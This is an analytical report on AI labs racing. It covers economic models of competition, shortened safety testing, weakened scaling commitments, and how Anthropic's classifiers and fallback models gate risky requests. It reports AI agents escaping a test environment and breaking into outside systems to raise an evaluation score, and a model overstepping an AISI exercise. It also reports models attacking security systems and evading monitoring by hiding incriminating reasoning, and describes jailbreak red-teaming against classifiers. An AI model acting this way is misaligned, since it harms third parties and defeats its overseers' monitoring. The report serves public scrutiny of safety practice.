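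The strength of the incentive also depends on the number of companies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but slows the firm down. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed.

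In their model, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI if the market is below a critical size, but above that size they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. The assumption most open to doubt is again that there is a finish line, with an enormous reward for the first firm to cross it.

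### Can two companies slow down without a government?

Real companies also watch each other and adjust. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their development speed at any moment, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the leading model's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time, and it usually becomes more likely as the gap widens. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's capability rises.

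The outcome depends on how the risk, which they summarise as an "effective hazard", compares with two cutoffs:

- **Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race.** This is the extra profit growth they get when both go at full speed instead of keeping to the safety threshold. If the hazard is smaller than that, neither firm has a reason to hold back for good.
- **Above (1 − *g*)α, they don't both race all the time.** This is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. If the hazard is larger, a leader gains by slowing down at least briefly, even on its own.
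- **In between, they may race or keep pace with safety.** Both firms would prefer to slow down together, but each will race if it expects the other to.

For example, if *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between the cutoffs, two profit-seeking firms can restrain themselves without government intervention if each believes the other will reciprocate.

Joint restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can see its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model. A firm that secretly speeds up then has time to build a lead before the other reacts. Over much of the middle range, joint restraint survives only if that reaction comes soon enough. Internal models, which outsiders know little about, therefore matter commercially.

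The model's weakest assumption is that safety progresses at a fixed speed. Anthropic defends selling AI by arguing that revenue and stronger models speed up safety research. If Anthropic is right, the firms' own choices move the threshold, and slowing down would also slow safety research, an effect that Fudenberg and Koh leave out.

### How much faster does a race go?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on this. Three companies choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. The race covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of AI research and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A company's payoff is

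e^(−*H*) × e^(−*rT*) × (Π*p* + *B*).

The first term is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, where *H* is the industry's accumulated risk. The second discounts the value of a late arrival at time *T*, at a monthly rate *r*. In the last term, Π is the prize for commercial leadership, *p* is the company's chance of winning it, and *B* is the company's value without it.

Gan then asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce the accumulated risk before a company accepted it. In a race between *N* companies the answer is

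*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. If one rule bound all the companies, the answer would be just *r*. The difference has two sources. A catastrophe would destroy every company's future profits, but each counts only its own loss, which turns *r* into *Nr*. The other part comes from the chance to take the prize from someone else. With Gan's figures, a racing company demands a reduction of 8.3% for each month of delay, and companies under a common rule would settle for 0.25%.

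| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing, head start matters half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three racing, head start matters twice as much | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
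| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest for the prize, while each company still ignores its rivals' losses, lowers the risk from 75% to 12%. Making each company count those losses, but keeping the contest, lowers it only to 33%. The contest therefore accounts for 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule if Gan removes it first, and 39% if Gan removes it second, which averages to 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the average falls to 44%.

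These figures are less informative than they look. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability, then worked out how strong the contest must be to produce that. The calculation therefore shows what would have to be true for companies to race that hard, but it doesn't measure how hard they race. The unlimited common rule would come close to halting capability research, which no company has offered to do. The model also leaves out income from customers during the takeoff, so no company in it gains by selling a product early.

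### Customers who pay for safety

In all these models, competition gives companies a reason to neglect safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes a market in which competition can instead encourage companies to invest in safety. One AI company decides how much to invest in its model's safety, then supplies the model to several competing businesses. These businesses negotiate their fees, decide how much safety training to add, and then compete for customers. In the paper's example, the businesses are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies bear the cost of such mistakes, so they will pay for a safer model or use their own data to improve it.

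Each business aims for a total level of safety investment equal to

(β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1 + β)),

and tops up whatever the AI company has already done. Here *b* is the cost of having had no extra safety training, *A* is how strongly the business's profits depend on its costs, λ is the price of safety data, and β is how quickly more data reduces mistakes. The businesses generally invest *more* than would maximise the industry's combined profits, because each wants an advantage over the others. The AI company may invest too little, since the fees it negotiates give it only part of the benefit. Tsoy finds that a legal minimum would raise safety, although one that is too strict could drive the AI company out of the market.

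This explains well why a company would fix a chatbot that embarrasses its customers. But Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risk, and a travel agency has little reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help hackers. Tsoy's main economic model has only one AI company, so there is no rival to beat to market. It also assumes that safety training never makes an AI model less useful, but safeguards that block harmless requests do.

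The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) expects businesses and governments to buy more cautiously than consumers, who often can't judge a product's risks and may not bear them. If so, a company that sells mainly to businesses has a somewhat stronger reason to test for faults that would hurt its buyers.

### Proposals for slowing down together

A company that wants a slower race could slow down first. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that if it credibly commits to doing so, its rivals should slow down too. Gan finds a weaker response. If one of three companies almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs only from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as the same rule would achieve if it bound all three.

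In September 2026, Dario Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back the development of tools for it. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. Support from rivals matters in the middle range that Fudenberg and Koh describe, because each firm's restraint depends on what it expects the other to do. But public statements are easy to make, and each company would still need a way to check whether the others were slowing down.

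Later that month five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". Each company promised internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so Gan concludes that it won't slow the race. It might still make the race safer. In Gan's calculations, if every company raised the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the companies would race harder.

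A binding agreement on speed could conflict with competition law, which restricts deals between rivals. US guidance is to weigh the benefits of qualifying joint standards against their harm to competition. Gan suggests treating limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

Other proposals would make winning less valuable. Under a windfall clause, companies promise to share any extremely large profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) analyses the idea with a version of Armstrong's model, in which lower enmity makes losing to a rival more bearable. Companies could also publish all their capability research immediately. Gan calculates that they would slow to the pace a common rule would set, because nobody could get ahead. In practice, though, companies publish late and leave things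 out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

### What the models disagree about

In all the racing models, companies that decide separately can take more risk than they would if they decided together, but the models differ on what makes this worse.

Whether more competitors make the race riskier is disputed. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors conclude that they do, but one of those co-authors, Polborn, had earlier reached a different result in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In that paper's model, players push an unsafe activity towards an unknown threshold, and crossing it could destroy them all. The danger arises once there are two competitors, and adding more makes each of them less reckless. Whether to advise AI companies to merge therefore depends heavily on which model fits, unless the merger would leave only one company.

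Researchers also disagree about whether the prospect of a worse disaster would restrain companies. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher risk makes cooperation easier. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the risk makes no difference to the decision to deploy first. A catastrophe would hurt the leader and the follower equally, so the harm cancels out when a company compares leading with following. Tan calls the resulting conditions, in which companies deploy even though they expect to lose by it, the "suicide region", and proposes to eliminate it through liability or by sharing the prize. The two results differ largely because the models use different assumptions about the rival. One company's caution can prevent a lot if the rival will slow down in return, but prevents very little if the rival will deploy anyway.

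The two models also differ on whether transparency reduces risk, for a similar reason. In Armstrong's model, two maximally hostile teams (μ = 1) face a 50% chance of disaster when they know nothing about anyone's capability, and 67% when they know everyone's, because a team that knows a rival is close behind takes more risks. But those teams choose only once. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use the same information to detect when a rival speeds up and respond, which helps them keep to a slower pace. Companies release AI models repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's account seems closer to the current market.

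Most of these models focus more on the race to build a powerful AI than on when to start selling a finished one. A company could develop an AI quickly but release it slowly or with restrictions. The invented example at the start is closer to the release decision, but nobody has measured the numbers it needs: how much a month of testing lowers the chance of an accident, how much business a month's delay loses, and how much of the damage a company would end up paying for. The value of a head start matters especially, since halving or doubling it in Gan's model moves the chance of catastrophe from 49% to 81%. Nor has anyone measured how much harder AI systems become to make safe as they improve, which determines whether cheaper computing power helps or hurts in Jensen and colleagues' model.

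Companies probably already have some of the evidence, such as records of the serious faults their testers found in the week before each launch and the orders they lost when a rival launched first.

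## Has competition shortened testing or loosened safety commitments?

If the theoretical models of racing are right, companies under competitive pressure should test their AI systems for less time and make weaker promises to hold back risky ones. There is evidence of both, but it is much stronger for the promises, because companies publish those and rarely publish how long they test.

### From the end of training to launch

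OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) publicly describes, in unusual detail, what the company does with a finished model. It covers risks of "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

OpenAI's staff begin with automated tests for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI research. They decide in advance which scores would suggest danger. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses, because an attacker might get around the refusals. If the scores leave doubt, OpenAI can order a "deep dive", in which experts attack the model by hand or outside specialists study it, sometimes in a real laboratory.

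The results go into a report for OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, the panel also gets a report on the planned safeguards, how well they worked in tests and how much risk remains. The panel then recommends launching, testing further or strengthening the safeguards, and the company's leaders decide. OpenAI promises outside evaluation only when it thinks a launch warrants it and suitable testers are available.

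When Anthropic launches a model, it publishes a system card describing the model's abilities and safety tests. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company also publishes a fuller assessment, called a Risk Report, every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models, so most launches don't have to wait for one. The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" approve each report. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models being dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report too.

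Only a few testing and review times are public. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. It launched GPT-6 Astra, its leading model of September 2026, 27 days after concluding that the model might have reached its highest danger level for hacking. Outside reviewers of an Anthropic Risk Report get 30 days. Laboratory trials that measure whether a model helps people do dangerous biology are the slowest, and Anthropic (2026) complains that stronger models are already available by the time these trials finish.

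### Testing times and late reports

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to finish testing GPT-4o in about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff.

According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some evaluators only days to test a model, compared with six months for GPT-4. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that the model was o3 and that testers also complained of insufficient resources. OpenAI told the Financial Times that automation had made its evaluations more efficient and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

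*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the Financial Times relied on eight people familiar with the matter, a fairly large number for a leak. But comparing later testing with GPT-4's may exaggerate the cuts, because GPT-4 was a very large step up from its predecessor and OpenAI had to invent many of its tests along the way. More worryingly, someone who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities emerged only two months into testing. A test lasting a few days would miss such abilities unless the testers already knew to look for them.

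Several companies have also published their safety reports after releasing the model. In 2025, customers could use OpenAI's deep research tool and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google labelled experimental, for about three weeks before the reports appeared. xAI published its report on Grok 4 six weeks after release. OpenAI published no separate report for GPT-4.1, explaining that it wasn't a frontier model. A day after that launch, OpenAI promised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to keep publishing its findings with each frontier release. It did so for Astra, although the system card (OpenAI, 2026) records additions from later that month. A late report stops outsiders from objecting before people start using the model, though it doesn't prove that the tests were late.

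Companies also release models at short intervals.

| Company and year | Leading models | Days between releases |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 August), Opus 4.5 (24 November) | 75, 111 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 (9 June), Mythos 5.1 (1 September), Mythos 5.2 (9 November) | 84, 69 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | GPT-4.5 (27 February), o3 (16 April), GPT-5 (7 August), GPT-5.1 (12 November), GPT-5.2 (11 December) | 48, 113, 97, 29 |
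| Google, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 March), Gemini 3 Pro (18 November) | 238 |
| xAI, 2025 | Grok 3 (17 February), Grok 4 (9 July), Grok 4.1 (17 November) | 142, 131 |

If OpenAI or Anthropic tested every model for six months, it would usually have a successor ready before the tests ended. We can't infer from this how long either company actually tests its models, since it can start testing before training ends and work on two models at once.

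### Who else gets to test?

Outside testers can find behaviour that a company then has to explain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left the model's internet access on, as it normally did then, and the model ran without the safeguards used on Anthropic's public models. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI published its findings on 4 August, eight weeks after the model's launch. Anthropic investigated further and published its own analysis in October.

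AISI did not get the next model, Mythos 5.1, before its release. Anthropic declined to submit it but gave similar American organisations access, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) says this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. Later in September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not get new models from either company.

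This reduced outside scrutiny, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic rushed the release, because the company made time for American testers. Politics may better explain the choice, since in June the US government had briefly barred foreigners from using Mythos 5.

### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

A safety framework is a company's published rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it must do when it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By December 2025 there were twelve, which the non-profit evaluator METR compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve included safeguards for released models. Nine set conditions for halting a launch, and eight set conditions for halting development. xAI set conditions for halting a launch but not for halting development.

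Most frameworks use "if-then" rules, and OpenAI's has two thresholds. A model rated High makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before launching it. A model rated Critical creates a new route to severe harm, so OpenAI must have safeguards while still developing it. In biology, for example, a model is rated High if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat. In hacking, a model is rated Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems.

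These rules restrain a company only if it can tell when a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic found this much harder than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards as a precaution. Another company could use the same uncertainty as a reason to launch. The 2025 post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized OpenAI's High threshold for hacking as vague and found it unclear how much assurance the safeguards against misuse had to provide.

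In 2025, OpenAI also removed persuasion from its framework, and it now handles persuasion through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had made a mandatory test for political disinformation voluntary.

### Lowering requirements because a rival did

The same 2025 revision lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards in that area. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to support the claim that it is more protective.

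The argument for the clause is the same as the one against withholding models: strictness achieves little if criminals can get equal help elsewhere.

This reasoning becomes a problem when several companies follow it. Suppose, as an invented example, that OpenAI and a competitor each block 95% of attempts at misuse, and a third company releases an equally capable model that blocks 40%. OpenAI could argue that dropping to 50% adds little risk, because attackers already have the less protected model. The competitor could argue the same. Attackers would then have three poorly protected models to choose from, and the third company would have somewhat less reason to improve. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival would keep it from having the weakest safeguards, but how far it could lower them would still depend on the least protective company.

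The conditions are demanding, and OpenAI did not invoke the clause when it announced Astra's launch. But OpenAI can take rivals into account without the clause, because its Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models whenever it judges whether a launch is safe enough. The clause's conditions, including the public announcement, don't apply to that judgement.

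### Anthropic gives up pausing alone

Anthropic's original policy went further than most. In the 2023 wording quoted by PC Gamer, the company said it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up.

The promise always had an exception, which Anthropic later widened, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from 2024, let it do so if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

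The third version, of February 2026, removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first group includes its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic had planned to require itself to have security strong enough to stop a hostile government from stealing a model's weights, but it now recommends this to the whole industry instead. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strict requirements that it could relax if rivals were lax, whereas now it starts with looser ones that it will tighten if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

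Anthropic explicitly cited competition as a reason for giving up the promise. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", and the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement that Firstpost quotes. In the policy itself, Anthropic repeats its argument against stopping alone but acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", which means it gave up the promise before the promise had made it lose the lead.

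It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models it calls "highly capable". A model qualifies only if it can replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the speed of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until it is at least as safe as they are.

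Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when models of AI races predict the most danger. Both also require good information about other companies' unreleased systems, which those companies keep secret. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it has not committed to pausing.

Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but later changed their minds. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause, and thought it better to be honest about that. The old rule also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger enormous costs. The drawback, in their view, is that an actual pause would have shown the world that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and a report admitting to high risk while the company carries on won't have the same effect. They also worried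 that other companies would weaken their own commitments without adding new reports.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders went further and thought Anthropic had broken its word. The exception makes that charge less clear-cut, but Williams and Freund accept that Anthropic let people believe the promise was firmer than it was.

The honesty argument depends on how frank Anthropic is in its Risk Reports, which it writes itself. It must get an outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information, or if the Trust asks for one. The Trust gained that power in April 2026. In July, however, Anthropic slightly narrowed guaranteed access to the unredacted reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

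### OpenAI pauses for two weeks

Five months after Anthropic dropped its commitment, its main rival, OpenAI, paused some of its training. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two other companies' systems while trying to raise their score on a hacking evaluation. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scores on practice tasks, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. It used the time to isolate its research computers better and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

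OpenAI's decision to accept what it called great cost and delays is the best counterexample to the idea that competition always overrides safety. The company now uses extra computing power equal to roughly a fifth of what the work it monitors uses. It faced competition at the time, since Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 two days before Astra.

But OpenAI had an unusually strong reason of its own to stop the training. The break-in was public, could have happened again, and started inside OpenAI's systems. Altman said it was the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI might not have stopped for a risk that fell mainly on people outside the company.

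OpenAI also applied its framework to Astra more loosely than the 2025 text suggests. Under that text, OpenAI would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified what Critical-level safeguards must achieve, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August it still described the update as future work. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared the model Critical and its safeguards sufficient. OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations two days later, and Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that ordinary customers would get it within days, without its most powerful hacking abilities.

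OpenAI did a lot of work in those weeks, including a test of whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. The previous model tried to in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also discloses that Astra is better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI judged this acceptable because Astra otherwise broke fewer rules. Outsiders can't easily check that judgement against the framework, because OpenAI had not said in advance what a Critical model had to achieve.

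### Does pausing alone hand over the lead?

Nick Moës, who directs the think tank The Future Society, argues that OpenAI risks being "replaced by Anthropic" if it keeps slowing down while others don't. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reports his conclusion that a pause will last only if it covers the whole industry.

Whether a company would lose its lead by pausing depends on how long it pauses. It can recover from a two-week delay, which is short compared with the two or three months that usually separate one leading model from the next. A six-month delay could leave it two models behind. The argument that pausing would lose the lead also assumes that rivals continue at full speed. In Gan's model, rivals slow down somewhat when one company nearly stops, though much less than they would under a rule that applied to all of them. The risk of losing the lead is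 therefore a good reason not to promise an open-ended pause, but a poor reason to refuse a few more weeks of testing.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing down automated AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown to begin. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

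Anthropic had made a similar appeal on 4 June, warning that AI systems might soon be able to design their own successors. It wanted companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed for its IPO only days before the appeal. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 five days after the appeal.

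That timing is consistent with Anthropic's stated position that it would slow down if others did but won't do so alone, even though it looks hypocritical. The position's weakness is that it requires no action from Anthropic until somebody builds a way for companies to coordinate. In the meantime, a sincere company could offer proof, for example by letting outsiders verify how fast its training is going.

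### Are faster tests worse tests?

OpenAI's explanation for shorter testing is plausible, because an automated test that took months to design can be run again on the next model almost immediately. The company's 2025 framework describes automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases, and slower expert studies that check whether the tests measure the right things.

Many new models also differ only slightly from their predecessors. OpenAI notes that recent training methods let it improve a model with less new training than before, and that most launches can reuse existing safeguards. It would probably have learned little from repeating six months of work for GPT-5.1 that it hadn't already learned from GPT-5. Companies have gained experience too. Anthropic, for example, first activated its stricter protections against biological weapons in May 2025 and has been improving them since.

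Until October 2024, Anthropic had to assess its models comprehensively every three months. It then extended the interval to six months because the shorter schedule had pushed teams to test often rather than well. Automation may have eased that problem since, but it can't speed up a laboratory trial with human volunteers. Anthropic's models now pass the quicker biology tests, but those results don't settle how dangerous the models are.

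Longer testing before launch wouldn't catch every failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model, built to work alone for long periods, that failed in ways its pre-release tests had missed. Staff noticed the failures only during limited internal use, then suspended access and turned them into new tests. This supports gradual release at least as much as longer testing.

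The public record therefore fits either explanation for the shorter tests, and a mixture of the two seems likely. Companies could settle much of the question with information they already have:

- **Total testing effort.** If automation explains the shorter schedules, the number of tests, the staff hours and the computing power should have held steady or grown while the number of days fell. If companies are cutting corners, the effort should have fallen too.
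- **Large and small steps.** If companies test less because most models are small improvements, they should still take longer over a big jump. Astra fits this pattern, but the break-in also delayed it.
- **Rivals' launch dates.** Competition should shorten testing when a competitor is about to release something, whatever the size of the improvement. The other explanations don't predict this.
- **When testers found each serious fault.** If discoveries had almost stopped before launch, a longer test would probably have added little. If testers were still finding serious faults in the last few days, the company launched too early, however efficient its tests were.

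## How can one model be sold at two levels of risk?

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos have the same weights, so the difference between them comes from the automatic checks that Anthropic puts around the model and loosens for some customers.

### What happens to a request

Suppose a programmer at a hospital asks Fable to write code that breaks into the hospital's own login page, to test its security. A safety classifier checks the request first. If the request passes, Fable starts to answer, and the checks continue while it writes. If the classifier flags the request, a less capable model from Anthropic's Opus series answers instead, and the programmer sees a notice about the switch. Anthropic considers this fallback far better for the user than a refusal. The programmer might still get help reviewing the login code, but not a working attack.

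The fallback is automatic in Anthropic's own apps. Businesses that use the model through the API have to set it up themselves, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

As all models improve, it gets harder to find a fallback model that is useful but still weak enough to be safe. Fable 5.2 passes flagged hacking requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, although Anthropic now sells Opus 5.5. A possible reason is that in Anthropic's tests, Opus 5.5 without its safeguards scored 67.6% on a hacking test on which Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. As a fallback, Opus 5.5 could give attackers much of the help the classifier had just blocked, unless its own safeguards caught the request.

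### How Anthropic trains a classifier

Anthropic's method comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first write a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what the classifier should allow and block. In their chemical weapons example, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not instructions for purifying restricted chemicals.

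A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse requests then writes many examples of requests and answers, some that the rules allow and some that they forbid. Software translates and rewords these examples and disguises some the way attackers do. The researchers add ordinary harmless requests, then train another language model, the classifier, to tell allowed examples from forbidden ones. To change what the classifier blocks, they can rewrite the rules, generate new examples and train it again.

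Checking answers is harder than checking requests because users see an answer while the model is still writing it. After each token (a short piece of text), the classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. It stops the answer if that estimate gets too high, but the user may already have read part of it.

### Where to set the threshold

A classifier gives each request a score, and the company chooses the score at which blocking starts. With a lower threshold, the system misses fewer dangerous requests but blocks more harmless ones.

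Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company made this choice for hacking. At launch, Fable 5 blocked clearly dangerous requests, such as building a chain of attacks, and ambiguous ones, such as finding flaws in software. Anthropic also blocked a "safety margin" of requests that were probably harmless, much larger than for any earlier model. The margin gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that barely gets past the classifier reaches only these probably harmless requests.

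Even with an accurate classifier, most flagged requests can be harmless, because dangerous requests are rare. In a hypothetical example, customers send a million requests, of which 100 are dangerous. The classifier catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It flags 95 dangerous requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, so about 9% of the flagged requests are dangerous.

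Suppose the company lowers the threshold until the classifier catches 99% of dangerous requests but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The classifier now stops four more dangerous requests and blocks about 9,000 more harmless ones. If each wrong block wastes $1 of somebody's time, customers lose about $2,250 worth of time for each extra dangerous request stopped. That loss is very small compared with the harm if the request could have led to an epidemic, but large if it would only have defaced a website. A fallback makes a low threshold easier to justify, since the user loses less when the classifier is wrong.

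The share of sessions flagged is much higher than the share of requests flagged, because a session (one continuous piece of work with the model) can include many requests. If a session contains 50 requests and each has a 0.1% chance of triggering the classifier, about 4.9% of sessions will include at least one flag. Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5, under 5% of sessions, could therefore correspond to a low rate per request. This calculation is only a rough guide, because in practice flags cluster among people who work on the restricted subjects. Anthropic's figure also includes every trigger, without separating harmless requests from dangerous ones.

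### What the classifiers cost and what they stop

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version of their classifiers, with rewards of up to $15,000. The attackers had to find a universal jailbreak to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it. Nobody got answers to all ten questions that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's, and nobody got more than six answers with a similar level of detail to the unprotected model's.

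That early version refused too many ordinary requests, so the researchers built a less intrusive one to guard against chemical weapons requests. In automated tests, it refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. But the 3,000 hours of attacks were on the early version, so the experiment didn't establish that one system could both withstand such attacks and refuse few ordinary requests.

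Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They found that attackers could beat the older design, which checked requests and answers separately, but that successful attacks often made the model perform worse. On a test of difficult science questions, one attack cut its accuracy from 74% to 49% and another to 32%.

The researchers first replaced the separate checks with a classifier that reads each request and its answer together. This worked better but needed 50% more computing. They then split the work into two stages. The first classifier uses little computing and checks everything. It passes anything suspicious to a second classifier, which uses more computing and makes the decision. The first classifier can raise false alarms fairly often, because they lead only to a second check.

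In the final version, the first stage is a "linear probe", which uses numbers that the main model has already calculated while writing its answer. These numbers are called activations. The probe's score is

σ(*w* · *a* + *b*),

where *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are values learned in training, and σ converts the result into a probability. In the researchers' worked example, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. They trained the probe on averages over 16 tokens, so that one odd word wouldn't trigger it.

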